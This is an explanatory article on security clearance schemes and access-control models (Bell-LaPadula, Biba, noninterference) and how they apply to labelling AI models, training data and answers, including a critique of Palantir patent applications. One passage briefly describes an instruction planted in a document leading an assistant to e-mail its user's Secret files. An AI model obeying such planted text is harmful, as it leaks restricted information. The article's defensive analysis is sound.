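# Permission and clearance levels for data, models and users in AI systems

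## What is a clearance level, and which parts of an AI system carry one?

A clearance level is the limit an organisation sets on what a person may read. The organisation classifies its documents by sensitivity, and a person can read a document only if their clearance is high enough. Governments run the strictest schemes of this kind, but a company that keeps salary files from most of its staff does something similar. "Permission level" is the general term for any such rank or access right given to a group.

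Computers made these schemes harder to maintain. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 guide to computers that hold secrets at several levels, early computers cost so much that few defence organisations could afford a separate one for each level. People at different levels therefore took turns on one machine, and security officers worried about what a Top Secret job had left behind in memory or on disk. AI models raise a similar worry because training one is expensive, an organisation would like everyone to use the same one, and it may contain traces of documents from every level.

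### Clearance, classification and need-to-know

The US government sets the level of a piece of information by the harm its disclosure would do. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. A clearance is the matching level of trust, which the government grants a person after investigating them. A Confidential clearance gives its holder no right to see Secret information.

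A sufficient clearance alone does not let a person read every document at that level. The order also requires a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that the person needs the specific information for an authorised government task. Cryptosmith gives the example of Janet, who holds a Secret clearance for work on a cryptographic device. She may read Secret papers about that device, but not Secret papers about spy satellites or other cryptographic projects.

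An organisation can write a permanent boundary like this into the document's marking. Intelligence agencies do this with compartments, which are named categories that a reader must hold in addition to the required rank. Members of different compartments at the same rank cannot read each other's papers. The term "parallel groups" covers both these compartments and company divisions that must not see each other's files.

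Roles come from ordinary office computing, where listing permissions for each user individually takes a lot of work and leads to mistakes. In the role-based model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an administrator instead assigns people to roles, such as accountant or personnel officer, and each role carries a set of privileges. A role depends on a person's job, while a clearance depends on a judgement about trust, so neither can replace the other. A personnel officer may need the personnel files but lack the clearance to open one marked Secret. Some products check both. Istari Digital's *Infosec levels*, the documentation of a commercial file platform, describes a server that grants access only to a user with the right role, the right clearance and any special tags the file carries.

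### Rules set by an authority and rules set by the owner

In most office software, whoever creates a file decides who else can open it. In its glossary, NIST calls this *discretionary access control (DAC)*, in which the owner determines who gets access and what they may do with it. Classified systems add what NIST calls *mandatory access control (MAC)*, in which a central authority makes the decisions. The owner of a top-secret file can neither relabel it as secret nor choose who holds a top-secret clearance.

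Mandatory rules restrict even owners who have passed an investigation, mostly because a program runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. Cryptosmith describes an attacker who hides a macro, a small program inside a word-processing file, in a Confidential document and asks a colleague with a Top Secret clearance to look at it. When the colleague opens the document, the macro copies the colleague's Top Secret files into Confidential files that belong to the attacker. Owner-set permissions don't prevent this, because the attacker can set them to allow the copying. A mandatory rule blocks it by forbidding any program that can read Top Secret data to write where people with lower clearances can read.

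Any such movement of information to a lower level is called a write-down. An organisation can also lower a label on purpose, which is called declassification, but that requires an authorised decision. An AI assistant that works with its user's permissions is much like the macro. If it can read the user's Secret files and also send e-mail, one mistake, or one instruction that an outsider has planted in a document, is enough to make it e-mail the contents of those files.

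### An organisation with two divisions

An organisation might have three ranks, Public, Confidential and Secret, and two parallel divisions, A and B. Each document carries a label giving its rank and any divisions it belongs to, such as "Confidential, A" or "Secret, B". Public documents belong to no division, and anyone may read them.

Maria, an analyst in division A, has the clearance "Confidential, A". She can read the Public documents and A's Confidential ones. If she were promoted to "Secret, A", she could also read A's Secret documents, but she could still read only the Public documents from division B. If the divisions ran a joint project, its papers might carry the label "Secret, A and B", and only someone with Secret rights in both divisions could read them. The ordering of labels behind these rules has a precise mathematical form.

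### Where information sits in a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far, using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, liken this to compressing the text. The comparison is loose because nobody can point to where a given document sits in the weights, but it is useful because the model can still reproduce parts of some documents word for word.

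Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller collection, such as an organisation's own documents. In Özgür and Uygun's illustration, the first training takes more than ten terabytes of text, over 6,000 processors, twelve days and $2 million, and fine-tuning takes one day. The largest models cost far more than that. Because fine-tuning takes so much less than the first training, an organisation that would never train a model from scratch may well fine-tune one, and so put its restricted documents into the weights. It can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator can attach to the shared model or leave off without changing the shared weights.

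In ordinary use, the weights do not change while the model answers. Anything else that shapes the answer has to be in the context window, which is the text the model processes for that request. This text includes the question, earlier messages and the operator's instructions. In retrieval, software also searches a document store for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context. Retrieval lets a model whose training ended in 2023 answer questions about the 2024 European football championship, to use Özgür and Uygun's example.

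An agent is a model connected to tools. Its output can trigger actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and the results come back into the context. Many operators log questions and answers. These logs are easy to forget when assigning levels, but a record of a conversation about a Secret document can contain as much Secret material as the document.

| Place | How information gets there | What it takes to remove it |
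|---|---|---|
| Weights of the shared model | Training and fine-tuning | Usually, training again without the document |
| Adapter | Fine-tuning on a chosen collection | Leaving the adapter off |
| Context window | Questions, retrieval, results from tools | Starting a new conversation without it |
| Document store | People file documents | Deleting the document |
| Logs | The operator records conversations | Deleting the record |

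### Levels for data, for the model and for the request

Data are the most familiar part of an AI system to carry a clearance level, and they include the answers a model produces. The Obama administration's order requires anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", to carry over the markings of the source. By that standard, an answer that paraphrases a Secret document is also Secret. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A model trained on thousands of unclassified files can produce such combinations without anyone planning it.

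A model's level can mean two things. It may be the highest level of data that people are allowed to put in. Cryptosmith uses "clearance level" in this sense for computers and locked rooms, and GovTech Singapore's *Generative AI*, a security template for government agencies, rates a generic system "Up to Confidential, Sensitive High". Or the level may describe what the weights already contain, and so restrict who may see the answers. The two levels can differ, because an organisation may approve a model for Secret questions even though its developer trained it only on public text. Fine-tuning that model on A's Secret files doesn't change the input limit, but the weights then contain Secret material.

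Parts of a model can have levels too. Özgür and Uygun propose a model made of separately trained sections, called experts, one for each combination of job role and level. Four roles and five levels (NATO's four classifications plus "not classified") give twenty experts. The software leaves out those for which the user lacks the role or clearance. Their paper does not report any test of the design.

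RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defines security levels SL1 to SL5 by how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft. SL1 covers protection against amateurs, and SL5 covers protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels do not determine who may read what. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also grades protection by type of attacker, in this case for research know-how, but its measures include need-to-know rules and compartments, which limit who may read what.

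The request carries a level because people do not always work at the top of their clearance. In another of Cryptosmith's examples, Cathy is cleared for everything on her system, including both compartments, Ace and Bar. But a program she runs at the level "Secret Ace" cannot read anything marked Bar or Top Secret. The same restriction is useful with an AI assistant. A director with Secret rights in both divisions who is drafting a memo for Maria's team can send the request at "Confidential, A", so that the software retrieves only what the team may read.

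### Why a file server's check does not cover an answer

Suppose Maria wants to know which of division A's factories will close next year. The plan is in a document labelled "Secret, A", which she requests from the file server. The server compares her clearance with the document's label. Her division matches but her rank is too low, so the server refuses. If her rank had been high enough, the server would then have checked whether the document's owner allows her access. Her clearance and the document's label were both set before she asked, and the server refuses before it reads any of the plan from the disk.

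She then puts the question to the division's assistant, a language model that A's engineers fine-tuned on all the division's documents, including the closure plan. Maria is an authorised user of the assistant, so the login check lets her through. She doesn't name a file in her question. The model generates its answer word by word from the weights, and the answer is that the Lindau factory will close in March.

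The file server did not check anything because nobody opened a file. The sentence on Maria's screen has no label, and a search for copied text could miss it because it may not match any sentence in the plan. She has still read Secret information. Disclosure to someone whose clearance does not cover the material is called leakage.

Özgür and Uygun describe a cruder version, in which a user cleared for Confidential documents gets a NATO model to reproduce a Secret one. They cite the *New York Times*'s lawsuit over OpenAI's models as evidence that suitable prompts can make a model reproduce training documents verbatim. Software can at least look for verbatim copying, but a one-line paraphrase can do the same damage.

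If the engineers had left the plan in a document store instead of training the model on it, the old check would still work, because the search software could compare Maria's clearance with each document's label before placing anything in the context. Once the plan is in the weights, only the model as a whole can be labeled. Refusing Maria access to the model would protect the plan, but she would also lose its help with all the Public and Confidential documents she is entitled to read.

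## How do higher and parallel levels fit into one scheme?

Maria's organisation separates information by level and by division. Secret ranks above Confidential, but neither division ranks above the other. A computer that enforces both kinds of boundary needs a single way to compare any two labels and a rule for what programs may do with information once they have read it.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published the best-known rules in 1973 at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. The Pentagon had found that its worldwide command and control system was vulnerable to Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. It therefore had to limit the system to people with Top Secret clearances, which was inconvenient.

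### No read up, no write down

The Bell-LaPadula model gives every running program its own label, which cannot exceed the clearance of the person who started it. The "no read up" rule prevents a program from reading files above its label, and the "no write down" rule prevents it from writing to files below that label. A program running at Secret can therefore read Public files and write Secret ones, but it cannot copy a Secret file into a Public one.

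The second rule, which is less obvious than the first, is meant to stop programs like the macro that copied a colleague's Top Secret files for its author, but it works only when information moves between levels. As Sandhu (1993) points out in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, the rules would not help if the macro's author also had a Top Secret clearance, because the copy would stay at the same level.

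The ban on writing down applies to programs, not people. Someone with a Secret clearance may write a Public press release, because the organisation trusts its staff to leave the secrets out. They log in at Public to write it, so their word processor can't reach any Secret file. Programs aren't trusted in this way, because the operating system doesn't track what a program does with its input. It must treat anything a program writes as if it might contain anything the program has read. The same assumption is a sensible starting point for a language model with a Secret document in its context.

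The rules allow writing up, so a Public program can overwrite a Secret file even though it isn't allowed to read it. Some systems avoid this by letting programs write only at their own level.

Bell and LaPadula also required the owner's permissions to allow each access. They proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every step obeys the rules, every later state is secure as well (summarised in Portland State University lecture slides, 2008). John McLean showed how little this guarantees by inventing System Z, a design in which a user can ask the administrator to lower any file to Public for a while. Everyone can then read everything, although no program has read up or written down. Bell objected that the model had no operation for changing labels, and McLean replied that nothing in it explicitly ruled one out. Later versions add a condition called tranquility, under which labels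 stay fixed while the system runs, or at least never change in a way that breaks the policy.

Even raising a file's label can leak information. If a Secret program relabels a Public file as Secret, Public users can no longer see it. A Trojan horse could send them a message by relabeling some files and leaving others.

### Comparing any two labels

With groups as well as ranks, "above" and "below" need a more exact meaning. A label is a pair, made up of a rank and a set of groups. Label X dominates label Y when

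rank(X) ≥ rank(Y) and groups(X) ⊇ groups(Y),

which means that X has at least as high a rank and includes every group in Y. A program may read a file if the program's label dominates the file's, and it may write to a file if the file's label dominates the program's.

Maria's organisation has three ranks and two divisions. A label can include neither division, A alone, B alone or both, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 labels. Maria's clearance is (Confidential, {A}). A document from the other division might carry the label (Secret, {B}). Her clearance does not dominate that label, because her rank is too low and she lacks B. The label doesn't dominate her clearance either, because it lacks A. Mathematicians call such labels incomparable, and allowing them lets one scheme hold parallel groups as well as ranks.

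Suppose an analyst with access to both divisions writes a report that draws on a (Confidential, {A}) document and a (Secret, {B}) one. The report's label has to dominate both source labels but should be no stricter than necessary. That label is the join, which combines the higher rank with all the groups from both sources, giving (Secret, {A, B}). The same calculation gives a candidate label for a model trained on both documents.

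Two labels also have a meet, which is the highest label that both dominate. It has the lower of the two ranks and only the groups that both labels share. Here the meet is (Confidential, ∅), where ∅ means no division. The meet is useful when one message goes to several people. If the analyst e-mails both Maria and a colleague cleared for (Secret, {B}), the message can draw on company-wide Confidential material but not on either division's files.

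| Document's label | Clearances that may read it | Can Maria read it? |
|---|---|---|
| (Public, ∅) | All 12 | Yes |
| (Confidential, ∅) | The 8 with rank Confidential or Secret | Yes |
| (Confidential, {A}) | (Confidential, {A}), (Confidential, {A, B}), (Secret, {A}), (Secret, {A, B}) | Yes |
| (Secret, {B}) | (Secret, {B}), (Secret, {A, B}) | No |
| (Secret, {A, B}) | (Secret, {A, B}) | No |

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, argued that any consistent policy has to combine labels in this way. If a program may put the sum of two numbers, *a* + *b*, into a file, the policy should also let it put *a* alone there, since the program could get the same result by setting *b* to zero. So the label of a combination must dominate the label of each part. And if *a* and *b* may each go into files at some level, their combination may go there too, because a program at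 that level could combine them afterwards. Denning added that the number of labels is finite and that one label, suitable for public information, is the lowest. An ordering that meets these conditions is a lattice, meaning that every pair of labels has a join and a meet.

The number of possible labels doubles with each new group, but organisations use only a few of them. Four ranks and eight groups give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, and Sandhu describes a lattice based on common military practice that uses 21 of them. Maria's organisation can use just nine, because its Public documents never belong to a division. But it can't drop just any label. Without (Secret, {A, B}), a report that combined Secret files from both divisions would have no valid label.

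### Protecting data from tampering

Bell-LaPadula prevents secrets from leaking, but it doesn't keep bad data out of important files. In 1975 Ken Biba proposed reversing its rules to do that. In Biba's model, a label records how much the organisation trusts the data to be correct. A program may not read data with a lower label than its own or write to data with a higher one. On a heart monitor, for example, the software that displays a patient's readings can use the calibration settings, but only a technician's program can change them.

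In a more flexible version, called the low-water mark, a program may read less trusted data but drops to the data's trust level when it does. An AI assistant that had read an e-mail from a stranger would lose the right to change the payroll file.

Sandhu shows that the two models are mathematically the same, with the ordering reversed. An organisation that wants both kinds of protection still needs two separate labels on everything, because with a single label for secrecy and trust, programs could read and write only at their own level. Steve Lipner designed a combined scheme for ordinary commercial data processing. It had 192 possible labels, of which he used nine, and it still had to let one kind of program write to a lower level.

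Since Vista, Windows has applied part of Biba's model. It gave Internet Explorer and everything downloaded with it a Low label, so that a malicious download could not alter most other files. By default, a Low program can still read them. Microsoft left out the rule against reading less trusted data. Enforcing that rule would have meant asking users for confirmation even more often.

### Clients who compete with each other

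Consultancies need a different kind of boundary, because a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential files should not advise its competitor. In 1989 Brewer and Nash described a rule for this, the Chinese Wall policy, which sorts clients into groups of competitors, such as banks or oil companies. A consultant may start with any client, but once she has read one bank's files she can't read another bank's. She can still work for an oil company. Her access depends on what she has already read as well as on her position.

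Sandhu fits this into a lattice by giving each label one slot per industry. A new consultant's clearance is (no bank, no oil company). After she reads the files of Bank 1, it becomes (Bank 1, no oil company). It might later rise to (Bank 1, Oil Company 2), but it never goes back down. The join of a Bank 1 label and a Bank 2 label is a special top label that the organisation gives to nobody, so the system refuses any request that would raise her clearance to that label. This is stricter than the arrangement for Maria's two divisions, where some people may hold (Secret, {A, B}) and work on joint projects.

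The ban on writing down still applies. If the consultant's program has read Bank 1's files, it can't write to a notice board that consultants for Bank 2 also read. The system also has to limit each person to one account, or a consultant could read Bank 1's files under one name and Bank 2's under another.

### What should a low user be able to notice?

All these rules restrict how programs read and write. They do not define what it would mean for no information to escape, a gap that Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture slides, points out in Bell-LaPadula. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition, called noninterference. Take everything that people have entered into a system, in order. Delete whatever the high users entered, and run the system again from the beginning. The system passes if low users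 see exactly what they saw before, whatever the original inputs were. If w is a sequence of inputs and purge(w) is the same sequence without the high ones, the condition is

low output(w) = low output(purge(w)) for every w.

If an assistant trained on division A's documents passed this test, Maria would get the same answer whether or not the Secret closure plan was in the training data.

A system can obey both Bell-LaPadula rules and still leak information. Suppose a Secret user has a file named "agents", and a Public user tries to create a file with the same name. If the system refuses, the Public user learns that the other file exists. Denning gives a smaller example, the instruction "if a = 0 then set b to 0". If b was 1 beforehand, anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program left b unchanged.

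A Secret program can also signal to a Public program by taking up a lot of memory and then releasing it, because the Public program can detect when its own requests for memory fail. Routes like this, which nobody designed for communication, are called covert channels. According to Sandhu, they can carry several million bits per second if designers make no effort to limit them. Servers that run AI models for several users at once also have covert channels.

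Databases have the same problem. Suppose a Secret user assigns a load of missiles to a ship. If the database still shows the ship as empty, a Public user may assign it another cargo. The American solution is a cover story, so the Public user might see engine spares bound for Cyprus. British systems display "classified", which is simpler to build but reveals that something is hidden. Strictly speaking, both solutions fail the test, because the Secret entry still changes what the Public user sees.

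Noninterference also rules out some harmless arrangements. Sending an encrypted Secret message over a public network changes what an eavesdropper can observe, so the network violates noninterference even if nobody can read the message. In 1986 David Sutherland proposed a weaker condition, nondeducibility, under which low users must not be able to rule out any possible high input. This turned out to be too weak, because a low user could be 99% sure of a secret without ruling out the alternatives.

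### How labels creep upwards

The first multilevel system, ADEPT-50, was older than the Bell-LaPadula model. It was a time-sharing system that let many people use one IBM mainframe at once. *The ADEPT 50 Timesharing System* records that the National Military Command System Support Center received it in May 1968 and three other government sites had it by January 1969. Together the four sites used it for about 2,000 terminal hours a month.

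Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* describes a system that gave each login session the lower of the user's rank and the terminal's, along with only the groups that both had. This is the meet of the two labels, and ADEPT-50 used it years before Denning's paper. As the session opened files, the system kept a running join of their labels and labelled every new file with it. Weissman called this join the "high-water mark", after the ring around a bathtub. A file created after the user had opened a Secret file would therefore be labelled Secret, even if it contained nothing sensitive.

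A shared dictionary is the usual example of where this can lead on a system that also raises the labels of existing files. When someone writing a Confidential letter looks up a word, the Public dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when someone checks a spelling for a Secret report. When someone then uses it to prepare a Top Secret briefing, it becomes Top Secret, and hardly anyone else can use it after that.

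ADEPT-50 would have avoided the problem with the dictionary, because it left the labels of existing files unchanged. Denning pointed out that this seemed to create a worse security flaw. By Weissman's description, a program with a Top Secret clearance could copy secrets it had read into an existing Unclassified file. A designer can prevent this either by raising the file's label, which brings back the problem with the dictionary, or by refusing the write, as Bell and LaPadula did. Refusing the write breaks ordinary software that expects to save its work.

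Groups make the drift worse. If a program reads a file marked "Secret Crypto" and then one marked "Secret Nuclear", everything it creates afterwards carries both markings. Before long, nobody may hold all the groups on the label. US officials in significant doubt about a document's level are supposed to choose the lower one, but a high-water mark always errs towards the higher one because the software can't detect when a new file contains nothing secret.

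### Why full multilevel systems stayed rare

People often have good reasons to move information to a lower level. An intelligence analyst may need to edit a Top Secret report into a Secret version for commanders in the field. The basic rules forbid this, so designers exempt certain programs and call them trusted. Bell-LaPadula doesn't help designers check that a trusted program is trustworthy, and a mistake in one can release anything it can read. Developers also exempted programs that had become unusable because they had accumulated too many labels. The trusted part could end up including much of the operating system, which made it expensive to evaluate and hard to have confidence in.

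*Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) collects the views of several people who had built or studied such systems. Lipner recalls an experimental military message system that required a series of awkward extra steps to send a less classified reply to a classified message. The US Air Force ran a multilevel version of Multics, an early time-sharing system, with eight ranks and 18 groups. Its engineers made e-mail less awkward by extending the mail program, but this meant trusting more code.

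Lipner also led the project that Neumann considers the closest anyone came to real multilevel security, a system for Digital Equipment's VAX computers. The system had about 50,000 lines of code and was most of the way through the US government's most demanding security evaluation when Lipner cancelled it for lack of customers. By then computers were cheap enough to give people a separate one for each level, so much of the original reason for sharing was gone. Companies weren't interested either, because they don't handle information the way governments handle classified papers.

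Other projects finished but achieved little. Between 1989 and 1999, Britain's Royal Air Force spent £500 million on a stores system with two levels, Restricted for items such as jet fuel and Secret for items such as nuclear bombs. After the Cold War, the government relaxed its classification rules. Almost all the information that was still Secret no longer changed, such as operating manuals, so the RAF kept it on a CD in a locked safe.

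Steven Bellovin, another contributor to Neumann's collection, calls multilevel security a "dead end". Bellovin's main example is a shopping website. No customer may see another's data, so the site would need a separate group for every customer, plus a trusted program to move information between those groups and the billing system. Bellovin once tried to protect sensitive data at AT&T in this way. The design needed trusted programs in many places, and so many people would have had to write them that no one could have been sure they were all correct.

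Neumann thinks better hardware could make small, tightly limited multilevel systems practical. Bell (2005) maintained in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* that the original work identified principles that still hold. Mandatory rules have a better record where there are few labels and little need for exceptions. Android, iOS and Windows all use them to protect their core components from malware.

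Most government computers now work at a single level, with a few guarded connections between levels. Strict separation of groups within a level prevents an agency from building one search engine for all its Top Secret files. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies relaxed many of the rules separating groups so that analysts could share more. The wider access made it easier for Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, to collect the documents he disclosed in 2013.

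## What level should a trained model have?

Maria found out about the Lindau closure because the assistant was trained on the labeled closure plan but had no label itself. The engineers could have labeled the assistant too and checked her clearance against that label, as the file server does with documents. But they would have needed a single label for the whole model, and the training documents had several different ones.

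### The cautious rule

An operating system that follows Bell-LaPadula assumes a program's output might contain anything the program has read. Training software reads every training document and writes the weights, so by the same assumption the weights might contain any of those documents. A person can then use the model safely only if they already had permission to read all of them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) adopts this principle for models that companies fine-tune on internal files.

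If the training documents have labels L₁ to Lₙ, the user's clearance has to dominate every one of them. A clearance does that exactly when it dominates their join, so one label is enough:

label(model) = L₁ ⊔ L₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Lₙ,

where ⊔ stands for the join. The public text from the model's original training has the lowest label and makes no difference to the result. Adding a document can raise the model's label or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

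Division A's assistant was trained on all the division's documents, so its label is (Secret, {A}). Maria's clearance, (Confidential, {A}), does not dominate that label, so the system should refuse her access. If the engineers leave the Secret documents out of the training data, the model's label falls to (Confidential, {A}). Maria can use that model, which was not trained on the closure plan. A model trained on everything from both divisions gets (Secret, {A, B}), the highest of the twelve labels.

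*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion using noninterference. Its test compares two hypothetical document collections that differ only in files a given group of users may not read. The system passes if, for every question from that group, each possible answer is equally likely with either collection. The test uses probabilities because training involves chance and can produce slightly different models from the same data. If the group's model learned only from files that everyone in the group may read, the system passes because both collections give the model the same training data.

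The join can still be too low, because a model may combine unclassified items into something that officials would classify. The model's level should therefore be at least the join, and an official may need to set it higher.

### Trading documents for users

An engineer can apply the rule in either direction. If she starts with the documents, she takes the join of their labels to find out who may use the model. If she starts with the intended users, she takes the meet of their clearances and trains only on documents labeled at or below it. Training on more documents usually reduces the number of people who may use the model.

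Suppose Maria's organisation has 1,000 staff and 10,000 documents, divided as follows.

| Training data | Model's label | Documents | People who may use it | Documents × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | (Public, ∅) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Public, plus A's Confidential | (Confidential, {A}) | 6,000 | 400 | 2,400,000 |
| Public, plus A's Confidential and Secret | (Secret, {A}) | 6,500 | 50 | 325,000 |
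| Everything from both divisions | (Secret, {A, B}) | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

Bhatt and colleagues use the measure in the last column to compare possible models when an administrator has no particular users in mind. By that measure, A's Confidential model is the best of the four. But the measure gives a canteen menu the same weight as a merger plan, and they suggest giving important documents or users more weight.

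With twelve labels, an engineer can try them all. Most companies instead keep a separate access list for each file, which makes finding the best combination of files and people NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the numbers grow. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut in which their software takes each distinct access list as a possible set of users and collects every document that all of them may read. It then adds anyone else who may read all those documents, and keeps the combination with the highest product. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

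### Palantir's application

*Systems and Methods for Security-Aware Large Language Model Training and Model Management*, a US patent application published in October 2024 (number 2024/0346388), describes a system built around matching levels. The Daily Upside's *Palantir Patent Highlights Need for Zero Trust Security in AI* identifies the applicant as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. The application's claims set out what Palantir wants to protect, and publication does not mean that the patent office has agreed.

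Palantir's reason for the system is that a language model, unlike a search engine, composes new text, which may include sensitive information from its training data. An organisation could declassify that information by accident.

The system gives levels to datasets, models and requests. Each level can include a security level, such as classified or unclassified, and an access level, which admits a group of users. These correspond to the rank and the groups in a label. One level is higher than another if models and requests at that level can use data from both, but those at the other level can't. For example, "Division A" is higher than "all company" because fewer people can read Division A's files.

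Divisions A and B are parallel. Palantir calls two access levels parallel when a model or request at one level can use that level's data but not the other's. This needs to hold in both directions, because as written the definition also fits a lower level paired with a higher one. For example, someone with all-company access can read all-company files but not division A's.

The administrator chooses a level for the model. The system then splits the training documents by level, selects those that suit the model, trains it and records the level in the model's metadata. When a request arrives, the system compares the request's level with the model's and allows or refuses it. If the model has both a security level and an access level, the system applies the dominance test, which requires the request to satisfy both.

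### Training on low data first

Palantir claims two ways of training on a lower and a higher dataset. In one, the system trains a model on the lower data and then continues on the higher data. If the engineers save a copy after each stage, they get a model for each level without starting again. In Maria's organisation, they could train on the Public documents, then A's Confidential ones, then A's Secret ones. The order matters because a model that began with the Secret documents would stay Secret whatever it learned afterwards.

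Parallel divisions need separate branches. B's engineers have to start from the saved Public model, because continuing from A's model would pass A's information to B's staff. Training in stages also makes errors harder to correct, because removing one that came from the Public documents means repeating every later stage. Later stages can also make a model worse at things it learned earlier.

The other method is to train one model on each dataset, send the request to both and combine their results with an "ensemble model". The engineers can then replace one model without retraining the other. They could also combine A's and B's models for a director who has rights in both divisions, without training a joint model. The combined answer needs the join of the two models' labels.

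Running several models for each question takes more computation than running one, and none of them has learned from all the data. Suppose A's files give the date of the Lindau closure and B's files show that Lindau is B's only supplier of a part. A jointly trained model might connect the two facts, but the ensemble can do so only if both appear in the separate models' answers.

Palantir also claims a version that gives the datasets different weights during training. A low weight reduces the Secret documents' influence, but the model is still Secret under the cautious rule.

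### Which model should answer?

An organisation with several models has to choose one for each request. Palantir's system finds the models at or below the request's level, then picks the one with either the highest or the lowest level.

Jonas, a manager in division A, has the clearance (Secret, {A}). If the system picks the highest-level model he is cleared to use, he gets the one trained on the most data. But the system then labels every answer (Secret, {A}), even one about the canteen's opening hours, so he can't forward that answer to Maria, who lacks that clearance.

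If the system picks the lowest model, Jonas can share the answer with anyone. But everyone may use the Public model, so a system that always picked the lowest would never use the others. Picking the lowest model that can answer the question well would make more sense, but the application gives no way to identify it.

Parallel groups also complicate the choice of the highest model. If the director can use A's Secret model and B's, but nobody has trained a joint one, neither is higher. The software has to ask her which one she wants or combine the two models' answers.

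Palantir's system may also let users switch levels, which avoids some of these problems. Jonas can ask his question at "Confidential, A", get an answer from the highest-level model available there and send it to Maria. Bhatt and colleagues would check everyone in the conversation, including the recipients of an e-mail the assistant is drafting. If any of them works outside the company, the assistant has to use a general public model.

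### Two rules that run backwards

Some passages of the application would cause leaks if an engineer followed them literally. Paragraph 28 describes access in the usual direction, where a user at level 3 can use models at levels 3, 2 and 1. Claim 11 likewise limits each request to models at or below the request's level.

Paragraph 35 has the system select training datasets whose level is "equal to or higher than" the model's, but it should select data at or below that level. Under the paragraph's rule, a model labelled (Confidential, {A}) is trained on A's Confidential and Secret documents but not the harmless Public ones. Maria's clearance matches the model's label, so the system lets her use the model, and she can again learn about the Lindau closure.

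Paragraph 43 allows a collection of datasets to take the lowest security level among its members. If someone puts the closure plan in a collection with a Public press release, the whole collection can become Public, and so can a model trained on it. The same rule applies to access levels, so A's files could become all-company files if someone grouped them with a staff newsletter. The collection should instead take the join of its members' labels.

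These are probably drafting mistakes. Paragraph 50 also reverses the rule for choosing a model, then states it correctly in the next sentence. The abstract begins with a system for "multiple-sensor object tracking", which is unrelated to the rest.

Both backwards rules would be right if the labels measured trust, as they do in Biba's model. An AI model that has to be reliable should learn only from data at least as trustworthy as itself, and a collection is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy member. But the application is about preventing leaks. Claim 1 doesn't settle the direction, because it requires only that the system split the data "based at least in part on" the model's level.

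### Does one Secret memo make the whole model Secret?

Under the join rule, if the engineers add one of A's Secret memos to the 6,000 documents used to train the Confidential model, the number of people who may use it falls from 400 to 50. Adding one of B's Secret memos as well reduces it to 10. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if a company trains a model on all its private data, very few people, or perhaps nobody, may qualify to use it.

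Labels drifted upwards in the same way in ADEPT-50, but a person could open an over-labelled file and see that it contained nothing secret, whereas nobody can check a model's weights by reading them.

The simplest solution for a single memo is to leave it out of the training data. The objection is more serious if the restricted documents contain much of what the staff need to know. The organisation then has to decide whether to train the model on those documents or keep them in a document store and use retrieval.

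Researchers at Microsoft disagree about how much an organisation would lose by relying on retrieval. Bhatt and colleagues consider fine-tuning more effective at teaching a model specialist knowledge, and see retrieval as an addition to it. Wutschitz and colleagues got better results from retrieval in a test of GPT-3 on about 40,000 journal articles. They treated the articles' authors as users with access to their own papers. The model saw the first tenth of an abstract and had to predict the rest, and they measured its perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better.

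Without any of the articles, GPT-3 scored 10.9. Fine-tuning on all of them improved the score only to 10.6, while retrieval from the authors' other papers lowered it to 9.7. On a second collection of papers, fine-tuning made the score worse, from 12.6 to 13.9, and retrieval improved it to 10.6. GPT-3 is an old model, and predicting abstracts is a narrow task. A company that wants a model to learn its house style or an unusual programming language might gain more from fine-tuning.

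### Labelling each answer

If the restricted documents stay outside the weights, the software can label each answer separately. Palantir has applied for a patent on this too. *Securing Large Language Model Output by Propagating Permissions*, the European application (EP4471641) by Telling, Majid and colleagues, describes software that records which data a model used to answer a question. The software then uses the permissions on that data to set permissions on all or part of the answer.

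The US version, which Prosecution Insights' *Securing Large Language Model Output by Propagating Permissions* tracks, adds some details. If a user asks the same question twice and the model uses different data the second time, the two answers can have different permissions. If another model takes an answer as input, the answer's permissions carry over to that model's output. The software can also redact part of an answer when someone without the right permission opens it.

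A complete rule has to include the model and the question as well as the documents:

label(answer) = label(model) ⊔ label(question) ⊔ labels of the documents used.

The question's label counts toward the answer's label because the answer may repeat part of the question. Suppose Jonas asks a Public model a Public question and the software retrieves one of A's Confidential documents. The answer gets the label (Confidential, {A}), and he can send it to Maria. If the software also retrieves the closure plan, the label rises to (Secret, {A}).

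Palantir's method covers only the data that the model uses while answering. If division A's assistant told Maria about Lindau from its weights alone, the answer would inherit no document permissions. This matters less when the model has never trained on the organisation's files. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, outside companies that host models for its AI platform may not retrain them on customers' data. Customers can still retrain their own private models, which then need labels.

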